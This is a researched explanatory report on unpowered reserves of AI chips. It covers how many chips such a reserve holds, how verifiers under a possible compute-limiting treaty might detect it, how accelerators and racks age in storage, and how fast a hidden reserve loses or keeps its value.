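# AI chips stored without power: how long they keep, what can be seen, and what verification must rely on

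## What is an unpowered reserve of AI chips, and why would an agreement limit it?

An unpowered reserve is a store of AI chips that the owner has bought but not installed, and could use later. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Some researchers have proposed that states restrain AI development by agreeing on how much of this hardware each may have or use. Chips in use are fairly easy to notice in large numbers, because a large data centre draws as much electricity as a small city and releases nearly all of it as heat, whereas chips in storage draw no electricity.

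Accelerators run inside servers, which are complete computers; a typical server of Nvidia's H100 generation holds eight. A rack is a cabinet of servers delivered as one unit. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators of the later Blackwell generation and 36 general-purpose processors. It is by far the most common form in which Blackwell chips reach customers, according to *Methodology*, the notes behind the research group Epoch AI's chip-sales database. Most Nvidia servers appear to come from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, so an accelerator often changes hands before it is part of a working machine. A limit that counted only racks would therefore miss loose chips, but counting chips requires someone to know what is inside each rack.

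Chips also differ in computing performance, so analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

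### Running, idle and unpowered

The word "unused" is often applied to both idle and stored AI chips, which a verifier has to distinguish. A chip is running when it is doing calculations. It is idle when the server is on but has no work for it. An idle chip still draws a fraction of its full power, gives off some heat, and can start a job within seconds. A stored chip has no electricity. It cannot respond over a network, and before it can do anything someone has to move it into a building with enough power and cooling, connect it and test it. A rack standing in a data hall with its breakers off is a borderline case, and an agreement would have to specify how to treat it. "Stored reserve" covers only chips that are both unpowered and uninstalled.

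Published counts do not separate these conditions well. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached the buyer and are ready to install, whether or not they are online. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. On these rough figures, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running, for ordinary reasons. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, though by late that year it was down to weeks. Some of the gap may also come from accounting, because a chip seller can record revenue before the final customer has the hardware.

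### What a limit would forbid, and why a party might hold chips back

The simplest agreement on computing power would cap how many AI chips each party runs. But a party could stay under that cap and own twice as many chips as it uses. A stockpile limit would cap how many chips a party holds, perhaps with an allowance for spares and for deliveries awaiting installation. Holding more than this would violate the agreement, even if the extra chips were never plugged in.

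As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how many AI chips a state may hold, and stockpile limits exist only as proposals. In a related proposal from 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil called for a treaty that would cap computing power globally. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists their paper in its references. Export controls restrict who may buy chips but don't limit how many a lawful buyer may keep.

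For a treaty, the most important motive for holding a reserve is breakout, the step from apparent compliance to open or secret use of forbidden capacity. A party with stored chips could keep to its limits until it decided not to, then expand as fast as it could find power, without ordering a single chip. Rivals watching factories and orders would get no new warning. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make two pessimistic assumptions that bear on this risk. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case a breakout would not need one giant building. The second is that better algorithms may greatly increase what a fixed amount of computing power can do, which would counteract the ageing of the hardware and keep an old reserve dangerous for longer.

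Some parties will keep a reserve simply as insurance, because chips fail, suppliers deliver late, and governments cut off sales. Chinese buyers have already had sales cut off. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia could legally export its China-specific chips from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025, with sales of a different model, the H200, to follow in 2026. Such interruptions give buyers good reason to buy ahead, even if they don't intend to break a treaty.

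Often chips sit without power only because they arrived before the building or the grid connection was ready. People have argued publicly about how many accelerators are waiting in the warehouses of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) is part of that argument.

Crated chips look the same whatever the owner's motive for storing them, so a limit has to work without knowledge of intentions. It also has to allow for ordinary delays, but an allowance large enough to cover a quarter's deliveries would also let an owner hold back that many chips on purpose.

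### An example reserve of 1,000 racks

Suppose a party to a future agreement keeps 1,000 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks in storage. The figures below are rounded.

| | One rack | Example reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 72 | 72,000 |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | about 180 | about 180,000 |
| Price | about $3.7 million | about $3.7 billion |
| Power draw when running | 120 to 130 kW | 120 to 130 MW |
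| Power draw in storage | none | none |
| Weight | about 1.4 tonnes | about 1,400 tonnes |
| Bare footprint | about 0.7 m² | about 700 m² |

Nvidia rates each accelerator in a GB200 rack at about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1,979 trillion for the H100. Each GB200 accelerator therefore has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 72,000 of them are equivalent to about 180,000 H100s.

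The price of a rack is less certain. The trade site ServeTheHome used a price of about $3.7 million for a GB200 rack in *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack*. Epoch AI collected lower estimates for the same rack, from $2.6 million (the bank HSBC) to $3.5 million (the research firm SemiAnalysis), while Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for the newer GB300 version. So $3.7 billion is probably too high for the example reserve, which could cost less than $3 billion. Either amount is small compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

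The racks would draw about as much electricity as 100,000 average American homes when running, not counting the cooling plant. In storage, the racks alone would cover less area than three tennis courts, though crates and aisles would take up several times that. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, so these racks are no longer the newest product.

The example reserve of 180,000 H100-equivalents would be a small share of the world's stock. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million, of which the reserve would be 1.2%. Using the later estimate of 20 million sold by the end of 2025, the share is 0.9%. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that rate holds through 2026, the total will be around 50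 million at the end of the year, and the reserve would be about a third of one percent of it.

The example reserve of 180,000 H100-equivalents looks larger when compared with a single developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million in December 2025. The reserve is therefore larger than OpenAI's total a year after it launched ChatGPT, and about a tenth of its total in December 2025. Anthropic used about 1.19 million in December 2025, between six and seven times the reserve. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so 180,000 should be enough for several.

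The reserve also matters more if the party holding it has fewer chips overall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ten percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million, and the example reserve would equal 9% of that.

A verifier cannot notice such a reserve as a gap in the world totals. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two. Nvidia's figures are the best documented, but even there Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, when the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disclosed 3 million. That difference is more than six times the example reserve. The world's stock also roughly tripled during 2025, so chip makers sold another 180,000 H100-equivalents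 about every five days. Finding 1,000 racks would take records of individual chips or shipments, because estimates built from revenue and press reports are far too coarse.

### What a verifier has to go on

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process that lets members of an agreement assess each other's compliance. They distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, which need no help from the state being checked, from cooperative ones, in which that state tries to show that it is complying. Satellite imagery and similar methods depend on signatures, which are physical traces that let outsiders detect an activity, such as waste heat, a new power line, or the construction of a large cooling plant.

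The case for building AI agreements around chips rests partly on traces like these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose briefs do not represent the UN's position, argues that computing power suits verification because it is necessary for advanced AI, detectable, excludable (one party can deny it to another), quantifiable, and concentrated among a few companies, with TSMC alone making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The argument for detectability is about large clusters and data centres, and it does not apply to chips stored in a warehouse. The rest of the case still largely applies, because stored chips can be counted and come from very few factories.

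Much the same is true of the methods the Board proposes. Some of them, such as tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, work only when the hardware is running. Human auditors can inspect a warehouse if they know where it is, and an employee with whistleblower protection can tell them. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could after about five years of serious effort. Such rules would not cover stored chips, which perform no computations. "We have no other chips" is also a negative claim, and Harack and colleagues list the lopsided burden of proof for such claims among the difficulties of AI verification.

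The remaining evidence is mostly records of who made each chip, who bought it, and where it went. A verifier can check whether the totals agree, a comparison that nuclear inspectors call a material balance. This report tests the claim that outsiders can find an unpowered reserve almost only through such records. If the claim is right, a verifier's best chance of finding a reserve comes when the owner acquires the chips, possibly years before anyone switches them on.

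## What happens to an accelerator in storage, and what conditions does it need?

A verifier should assume that a reserve of stored accelerators will keep working for years, and that newer chips will reduce its value before ageing does. Chips that Texas Instruments kept in storage for 10 to 21 years still soldered properly. Those chips were much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, so extending the result to accelerators is an inference, but the known ageing processes are slow in a dry room at moderate temperature. The parts of a server that do age on the shelf, such as coin cells and some capacitors, are cheap to replace. A verifier therefore can't count on accelerators spoiling within a year or two, which would help enforce a limit on reserves by forcing the owner to keep buying.

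### Loose chips, boards and racks

How well a reserve keeps depends partly on how fully assembled it is. A loose chip is a packaged accelerator, or a stack of the high-bandwidth memory that works beside it, not yet soldered to a board. An assembled board or server is already soldered, but it also has connectors, capacitors, firmware memory and often a coin cell. A complete liquid-cooled rack adds pipes, seals, power supplies and cold plates, which are metal blocks that carry coolant across the chips.

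NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a documentation page for the company's own version of the GB200 rack, lists 18 compute trays with five solid-state drives each, nine switch trays, and eight power shelves with six power supplies each. At that rate, the example reserve of 72,000 accelerators would also contain 90,000 drives and 48,000 power supplies.

The owner of an assembled board has to find the component that ages first, according to *Guidelines for the Long-Term Storage of Components, Subassemblies and Devices* (2014), a handbook from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association. The handbook gives no general storage life for boards because that component differs between designs. It recommends finishing all assembly work before storage.

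### What stops when the power is off

Much of what wears out a working chip needs electricity. In electromigration, flowing electrons slowly push metal atoms along the chip's wiring until a wire thins and breaks. This stops when there is no current. The thin insulating layers in transistors gradually break down only under voltage, so that stops too. Thermal cycling damages chips because silicon, solder and plastic expand by different amounts as they warm, so every swing between idle and full load strains the joints between them. A stored accelerator goes through only the room's mild temperature swings.

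Chip makers rely on this difference when they estimate storage life. Their standard life test keeps chips hot and under voltage. *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage* (Madsen, 2008) treats those conditions as the worst case, harsher than unpowered storage.

An accelerator in storage still undergoes chemical reactions and diffusion, the movement of atoms and molecules through solid material. These processes need only heat, water vapour or time.

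### Temperature and the Arrhenius equation

Many of these processes speed up with temperature in a regular way. In JEDEC's *High Temperature Storage Life* (2015), a test standard from the main semiconductor standards body, engineers model them with the Arrhenius equation. It gives the ratio between the ageing rates at two temperatures:

AF = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

AF is the acceleration factor. T₁ is the cooler temperature and T₂ the warmer one, in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy atoms need for the process to happen. Engineers often assume 0.7 eV when they don't know the exact mechanism.

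At an assumed activation energy of 0.7 eV, a year in a warehouse at 40°C (313.15 K) ages a part about as much as 3.7 years in one at 25°C (298.15 K). The difference between 1/T₁ and 1/T₂ is 0.0001607 and 0.7 eV divided by k is about 8,123, so the factor is exp(0.0001607 × 8,123), or about 3.7. At 10°C, a part ages at about a quarter of the 25°C rate. These results depend a good deal on the assumed activation energy, since the factor between 25°C and 40°C is 2.5 at 0.5 eV and 6.5 at 1.0 eV.

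The same equation allows a rough comparison between storage and use. In a product brief for the H100 card, NVIDIA (2022) gives 87°C as the processor temperature for thermal qualification. At 0.7 eV, a chip ages about 109 times as fast at 87°C as at 25°C, so ten years on the shelf at 25°C would age it about as much as a month of running at 87°C, or seven months at 60°C. The calculation leaves out electromigration and thermal cycling, which would make running harsher still. But some storage damage, most importantly corrosion, doesn't follow the equation at all.

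### Why humidity needs its own term

Metal corrodes in the thin film of water that forms on its surface in damp air, and the film thickens as relative humidity rises. The Arrhenius equation accounts only for temperature, so it gives the same result for a dry room and a damp one at the same temperature. Test engineers therefore run separate tests. Texas Instruments' *Reliability testing* describes one that exposes unpowered parts to heat alone, and another that exposes them to heat and high humidity to speed up corrosion.

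A widely used model, named after the engineer Stewart Peck, multiplies the Arrhenius factor by a humidity ratio:

AF = (RH₂ / RH₁)ⁿ × exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

RH is relative humidity, and n is usually close to 3. With n at 3, doubling the humidity from 40% to 80% makes corrosion eight times as fast, a bigger effect than the 15-degree rise in the earlier example.

The two terms can also work against each other. If an owner heats a damp storeroom from 15°C to 25°C without adding water to the air, relative humidity falls from 80% to about 43%. The extra heat alone would speed up corrosion 2.6 times, and the drier air alone would cut it to about a sixth, so together they cut it to about 40% of its earlier rate. Diffusion inside the solder joints still speeds up, because it needs no water.

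Chip makers use such conversions to estimate years of storage from a short test. Texas Instruments' parts routinely pass 240 hours at 121°C and 100% humidity, which Madsen equates with more than seven years at 55°C and 60% humidity. Peck's formula with 0.7 eV and an exponent of 3 gives about eight years for the same conditions. At 25°C it gives almost a century, but nobody has observed a modern chip for that long, and a formula fitted to hot, wet test chambers may not hold when extrapolated that far.

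### How moisture cracks a chip

The best-known storage damage appears only during soldering. The plastic of a chip package absorbs water from the air, up to 0.5% of its weight according to ZVEI. Soldering heats the whole package to more than 200°C and turns the water to steam. The pressure can split the plastic or separate the layers inside, which engineers call the popcorn effect.

Factories follow a common standard, J-STD-033, to prevent this. An older edition, IPC/JEDEC's *Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture/Reflow Sensitive Surface Mount Devices* (2005), sorts packages by how long they may stay in factory air at up to 30°C and 60% humidity before soldering. The limit is 168 hours for a level 3 part and 24 hours for a level 5a part, while a level 1 part has no time limit, even at 85% humidity.

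A part that has absorbed too much water needs baking. The default is 96 hours at 125°C for ball-grid packages wider than 17 mm and for any package with stacked chips. An accelerator with high-bandwidth memory fits both descriptions. Baking also oxidises the metal contacts and thickens the brittle layers in the solder. Unless the supplier allows more, the 2005 edition therefore limits total baking time between 90°C and 125°C to 96 hours, which one full bake of a large package would use up.

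None of this applies to a finished server unless someone repairs it. Its chips have already been through the soldering oven, and damp plastic does no harm at normal running temperatures. IPC/JEDEC also exempts chips in sockets. A large buyer is most likely to hold accelerators in servers or racks, which are already past the main moisture risk.

### Oxidation, brittle joints, whiskers and corrosion

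Bare metal contacts oxidise over years of exposure to air. The oxide keeps solder from spreading properly on a loose chip, and raises the electrical resistance of the connectors on a finished board. Unplugging a connector and pushing it back in is often enough to scrape its surfaces clean. ZVEI's handbook attributes this cleaning effect to strong contact pressure and friction, and recommends high-quality surfaces for contacts that carry only small currents.

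Inside a solder joint, tin reacts with the copper or nickel underneath and forms a layer of brittle compounds called intermetallics. Some of this layer is necessary to bond the joint, but a thick layer cracks more easily under strain. The layer grows by diffusion, and its thickness increases roughly with the square root of time, so doubling the thickness takes about four times as long. The growth is irreversible, but cooler storage slows it, and at 25°C it takes years or decades to matter.

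Tin can also grow whiskers, hair-like crystals that push out of a tin surface under mechanical stress. They can be several millimetres long and are at most about 10 micrometres thick. A whisker that touches a neighbouring conductor causes a short circuit. Lead-free solder makes whiskers more likely. They have no fixed timescale, since some appear early and many surfaces never grow any. A protective coating on the board slows their growth but doesn't prevent it.

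Sources disagree on how temperature affects tin whiskers. ZVEI says they grow mainly between room temperature and 80°C, and less in the cold. A trade column on I-Connect007 says the risk rises as temperature falls, and recommends 12°C as the best compromise with other kinds of ageing. Very cold storage can also cause tin pest, in which tin below about 13°C slowly turns into a crumbly grey form, although alloying elements such as bismuth hold it back. SAE International's *Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices* (2017) excludes whiskers, intermetallics and the diffusion of metal plating from its scope, on the grounds that they would occur whatever the storage conditions.

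Corrosion is easier for an owner to control. In humid air, metal is attacked by sulphur compounds, chlorine and nitrogen oxides, which come from vehicle exhaust, power stations, chemical plants and unsuitable packaging. Corrosion is very slow in clean, dry air, but it can shorten a board's life considerably near a busy road or the sea. Sealed bags with a drying agent keep out both the moisture and the gases. Once corrosion has eaten through a contact or a thin wire, the part must be replaced.

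### Why the date on the bag is not the life of the chip

Moisture-sensitive chips travel in dry packs, which are sealed bags containing a drying agent and a card whose spots turn from blue to pink as humidity rises. J-STD-033 requires the bag to keep its contents dry for at least 12 months when stored below 40°C and 90% humidity, so the 12-month shelf life on many labels is a minimum, not an expiry date. IPC/JEDEC's newer *Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture, Reflow, and Process Sensitive Devices* (2018) sets the same minimum.

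The packer largely decides how long the protection lasts by choosing how much drying agent to put in the bag. In the standard's formula, the amount needed is proportional to the number of months wanted, the surface area of the bag and the rate at which water vapour passes through its walls, so for a given bag, doubling the drying agent doubles the time. When the date has passed, the user opens the bag and reads the card. If it indicates dry, the chips can be soldered straight away; otherwise they need baking first.

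Bags often last much longer than their labelled shelf life. Madsen found that standard bags keep moisture low enough for 32 months, and that bags made for long-term storage do so for more than five years. Texas Instruments' *Product shelf life FAQs* defines shelf life as the time a customer can store a product without deterioration that might affect manufacturing. That definition concerns whether a factory can still solder the chip and has little to do with how long the chip will work.

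Buyers have nevertheless treated old date codes as a sign of bad chips. Until 1995, the US military required electrical retesting after three years, and it now forbids date limits on its orders. Madsen wrote in 2008 that the industry was still recycling large volumes of chips only because they had spent two years on a shelf.

An expired bag is not evidence that the chips in it have failed, so an agreement should keep counting them until someone destroys them or a test shows that they no longer work. Otherwise, an owner might write off a batch as expired and remove it from the declared total.

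### Flash memory, batteries, capacitors, paste and coolant

Boards and racks avoid the soldering problem but contain other parts that age. Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, is stored in memory that records each bit as a trapped electric charge. The charge slowly leaks away, and heat speeds up the loss. NVIDIA's brief lists an 8-megabit chip for the H100's start-up firmware, and a GB200 compute tray has management controllers with their own firmware. ZVEI lists charge loss as a storage risk but gives no timescale. According to Madsen, Texas Instruments' heat tests on its memory parts indicate that the data will last far beyond the product's design life. If firmware does degrade, a technician can rewrite it from a good copy, which must carry the manufacturer's signature if the card has secure boot. The solid-state drives may also lose data, but in a reserve of new machines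 they hold only software that the owner can reinstall.

Coin cells keep a server's clock running while the power is off, and sometimes preserve its settings. ZVEI puts the life of non-rechargeable lithium cells at 8 to 15 years. A connected cell drains a little faster, because a leakage current of one microampere uses 8.76 milliampere-hours a year, enough to empty a 100 milliampere-hour cell in about 11 years. A server with a dead cell starts up with the wrong time and may reject valid security certificates until someone corrects the clock, but replacing the cell solves the problem.

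Aluminium electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the current in power supplies, are probably the first electrical parts to need attention. They rely on a very thin oxide layer that deteriorates without voltage, and ZVEI advises against storing them for more than three years without extra measures. When voltage returns, the capacitor leaks too much current at first, but the oxide repairs itself over several hours. A technician can therefore recondition a power supply by applying voltage carefully before it has to carry a load. Other capacitors are less trouble. Many ceramic ones lose some capacitance over time, but designers allow for this, and heating above 120°C restores it. ZVEI knows of no shelf-life limit for solid tantalum ones.

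Thermal paste fills the microscopic gaps between a chip and its heat sink or cold plate. Over the years its liquid part can separate or evaporate, and the dried layer conducts heat poorly. Heat drives the drying, so it should be slow in a cool room, but how long it takes depends on the paste. The fault appears only under load. According to NVIDIA's brief, an H100 card halves its clock speed at two degrees over its temperature limit and shuts down at five degrees over. Cleaning the surfaces and applying new paste fixes the problem. This is simple to do on one card, but repeating it on 72,000 accelerators would take a lot of labour.

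Liquid-cooled servers face risks in storage that air-cooled ones don't. Water left in the pipes can freeze and burst them, and over months or years stagnant coolant can corrode metal, grow bacteria and leave deposits in the narrow channels of a cold plate. A factory-new rack may never have held any coolant. Lenovo ships its version of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack filled with pressurised nitrogen, which keeps out air and moisture, according to its *Environmental specifications*. A rack that has been used in a data centre needs to be drained and dried before storage. A reserve of new racks can therefore age differently from a reserve of used ones.

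### Storage conditions in the standards and manuals

Nvidia's public documents contain little about storage. The H100 brief gives only operating temperatures, and the environmental table for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell chips, covers only operation, at 10 to 35°C and 20 to 80% humidity. Lenovo, which builds machines around Nvidia's boards, does give limits for switched-off equipment.

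| Item | Temperature | Relative humidity | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, filled with nitrogen | −40 to 70°C | not given | Lenovo |
| Same rack with deionised water inside | 5 to 70°C | not given | Lenovo |
| Same rack with glycol coolant inside | probably −10 to 70°C | not given | Lenovo |
| Server tray with GB200 boards, powered off | 5 to 45°C | not given | Lenovo |
| Same tray, in shipping or storage | −40 to 60°C | not given | Lenovo |
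| Chips in a sealed dry pack | below 40°C | below 90% | IPC/JEDEC |
| Electronic components in general | 15 to 40°C | 30 to 70% | ZVEI |

Lenovo lists the minimum temperature for glycol coolant as both 10°C and 14°F, but 14°F is −10°C. The Fahrenheit figure is probably right, because a 25% propylene glycol mixture freezes at about that temperature.

The widest ranges in the table are limits for avoiding damage, not advice for storing a rack for ten years. At 70°C, a part ages about 36 times as fast as at 25°C, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The ZVEI range is closer to what an owner would want over the long term, but it conflicts with the trade column's recommendation of less than 5% humidity. Very dry air protects loose chips from oxidation, and J-STD-033 allows unlimited storage in a cabinet at 5% humidity. But ZVEI warns that plastic housings and connectors can shrink and turn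 brittle when the air is too dry, so air that suits loose chips may be too dry for a rack.

Several standards deal specifically with storage over many years. JEDEC's JEP160, from 2011, sets out best practices for wafers, bare chips and packaged devices. SAE International's *Long-Term Storage (LTS) of Electronic Devices* (2025) also covers electronic assemblies, and one part of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) storage standard covers boards, complex packages and memories. Their common advice is to keep the hardware dry, clean, at a steady moderate temperature and safe from static electricity. An ordinary dehumidified warehouse can provide these conditions.

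### What old chips show about accelerators

The best direct evidence on long storage comes from Texas Instruments. *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices* describes tests that Smith, Lange and colleagues ran in 2020 on 56 lots of chips stored for 10 to 21 years below 30°C and 80% humidity. They baked samples for four hours, placed them on solder paste, ran them through an oven at about 240°C and inspected the joints. None of the 483 parts listed failed. If the samples were representative, the true failure rate for parts like these is probably below about 0.6%. The humidity cards still showed dry conditions, and the team identified no failure mechanism. Texas Instruments then decided to drop its limits on storage time.

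The company sells these chips and benefits if they can be stored longer, so its results call for some caution. But its two earlier studies had similar results in harsher conditions, in warehouses at up to 40°C and 90% humidity. Madsen examined 20 types of device stored there for 2 to 17 years and found no sign of corrosion or poor soldering.

The devices in the other study are more like accelerators in that they attach through a grid of solder balls. In *BGA Package Component Reliability After Long-Term Storage*, Key, Lange and Madsen (2009) examined 11 devices, cut open some of the balls to look for abnormal intermetallic layers, and found none. They concluded that the shelf life is more than ten years. However, the devices they cut open were only about two to seven years old, and the two oldest samples, from 1999, were only visually inspected and soldered.

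None of the three studies included an accelerator, high-bandwidth memory or a complete server. The largest package in the 2020 tests had 104 connections, while an accelerator package has thousands and also holds several pieces of silicon and stacks of thin memory chips. The materials are broadly the same, so the same processes should be at work, but the safety margins may well be smaller. A large package bends more as its temperature changes, one bad joint among thousands can disable it, and stacked memory has many more internal surfaces that could separate. Most of the tests also checked whether a chip could still be mounted on a board, although Madsen mentions a 2004 study that repeated electrical tests and predicted no problems for well over five years.

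Nearly all accelerators in dry, finished servers should still work after five years, and most probably will after ten. Any estimate beyond ten years is mostly guesswork. Anyone with a few dozen spare servers could improve on these estimates by storing them under known conditions and testing a few each year.

### Testing hardware after storage

Both the owner and the inspector of a reserve have reason to check whether it works. ZVEI recommends inspecting stored goods regularly to catch deterioration in time to act on it. For loose chips, the first things to check are the humidity card and the metal contacts. Sound waves, which Madsen used, can then reveal separated layers inside a package without opening it. Soldering a few samples shows whether the rest are fit for assembly.

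Before running a server or rack, technicians check for corrosion and leaks, replace coin cells, recondition the power supplies and reload any faulty firmware. Only a run under full load will show whether the thermal paste still conducts heat and the memory works without errors. Technicians can quickly test a rack from the factory for leaks by checking whether it has lost nitrogen pressure.

An inspector can test a random sample instead of the whole reserve. If 300 accelerators chosen at random all work, the inspector can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the reserve works. GB200 trays hold four accelerators each, so the sample could come from as few as 75 trays. It would be better to pick trays from 75 different racks, and one accelerator from each of many more, because neighbouring chips share the same storage history. Smaller samples are enough to disprove a large claim, such as an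 owner's report that half the reserve has failed with age. If that were true, the chance that 20 randomly chosen accelerators would all work would be about one in a million.

The test has to check the accelerators themselves. A rack may fail to start because of a bad power supply or a leaking hose while all 72 of its accelerators still work, and its owner could get it running again with ordinary spare parts.

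## How long does a stored reserve stay worth having?

A stored reserve should keep working for years, but it quickly becomes obsolete as other buyers install newer, faster chips. At recent rates of chip production, a reserve loses more than half its share of the world's computing capacity each year. An agreement that froze production would stop that loss, and a hidden reserve could then matter for as long as the chips worked.

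How much the lost share matters depends on the owner's goal. Overtaking rivals takes a large share of the world's capacity, but training a particular forbidden model takes only a certain amount of computing, and that amount falls every year as algorithms improve.

### How growth dilutes a reserve

A simple formula gives a reserve's share of world capacity after t years:

share = s₀ × f / gᵗ

Here s₀ is the starting share, f is the fraction of the stored chips that still work, and g is the factor by which world capacity grows each year. In January 2026 Epoch AI put g at about 3.3, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If no stored chips fail, the example reserve of 180,000 H100-equivalents falls from a 1.2% share to 0.36% after one year and 0.11% after two. The two-year share would be 0.16% if g were 2.7 and 0.07% if g were 4.1.

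Growth has slowed from roughly six times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. At 2.5 times a year, the reserve's share is 0.48% after one year and 0.19% after two. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant, and the slowdown could be temporary, until Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

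Both growth rates describe the chips sold each quarter, but the formula depends on the growth of the total stock. Stock growth approaches sales growth if sales keep growing at a steady rate. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year were about 13 million. If annual sales then multiply by 2.5 each year, the stock multiplies by about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027. Using the sales rate therefore slightly understates the dilution.

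Storage failures matter little compared with growth elsewhere. With g at 2.5, the owner would have to lose 60% of the stored chips in a single year for failures to reduce its share as much as that growth does.

Individual competitors can outgrow a reserve even faster than the world as a whole does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year by the end of 2025. Another year at that pace would reduce the example reserve from about 10% of OpenAI's total to 2.6%. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, already has about eight times the reserve's capacity, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have about 20 times the reserve's capacity by January 2028.

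New products also arrive quickly. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell chips made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue in the next quarter. By autumn 2025 an upgraded version, the B300, made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales. A buyer who stored GB200 racks at launch had the previous model within a year.

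Measuring in H100-equivalents may understate the loss for some work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If newer hardware explains the difference, the reserve's share of agent capacity would fall from 1.2% to 0.26% in one year. Any part of the difference that comes from better software would also benefit the stored chips once they were running.

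### What a production freeze does to a reserve's value

If an agreement stops factories from making AI chips, world capacity stops growing, g becomes 1, and a 1.2% share stays at 1.2%. The agreement therefore preserves the value of any reserve that a party has hidden.

In practice the hidden reserve's share would probably rise, because running chips wear out much faster than stored ones and nobody could replace them. Epoch AI puts the typical working life of a chip at three to six years, though owners would presumably keep chips longer during a freeze. If the world lost 10% of its running capacity each year (an illustrative figure), the reserve's share would reach 2.0% after five years.

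A milder agreement might cap annual production at its current level. The stock would still grow, but by the same amount each year. The stock tripled in 2025, so that year's sales made up two-thirds of the year-end total. The table uses this ratio for the capped case and assumes that no stored chips fail.

| Years in storage | Growth of 3.3× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | Annual production capped | Production frozen | Frozen, with 10% of running chips lost each year |
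| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.36% | 0.48% | 0.72% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.51% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.40% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The table starts from the January 2026 count of the world's chips. Using the later estimate for the end of 2025 would lower every figure by a quarter.

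A freeze therefore makes the baseline declaration, each party's first statement of the chips it holds, much more important. If a verifier misses 1,000 racks at the start, they will be a minor part of world capacity within three years if production is growing quickly, but under a freeze the mistake lasts as long as the hardware does. Parties that expect a freeze also have a reason to stockpile, since chips bought just before it would keep their value unusually well.

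### Better algorithms make old chips more capable

The dilution model only compares a reserve with everyone else's chips. It leaves out that the reserve can do more in absolute terms as researchers find ways to reach the same result with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the newest estimate of this effect. Its best guess is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

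Taken literally, the central guess means that in two years the example reserve could do training work that would take 18 million H100-equivalents today, nearly the world's stock at the end of 2025. The figure is 720,000 at the low end of the interval and 450 million at the high end. The central figure is too uncertain for planners to rely on, but even at the low end, the reserve could do four times as much training work two years from now as it can today.

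Other estimates vary just as widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing any model has needed to reach a given score. Its headline estimate, a gain of about 60 times a year, depends on subjective weights for the different scores. For running models rather than training them, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of around three times a year.

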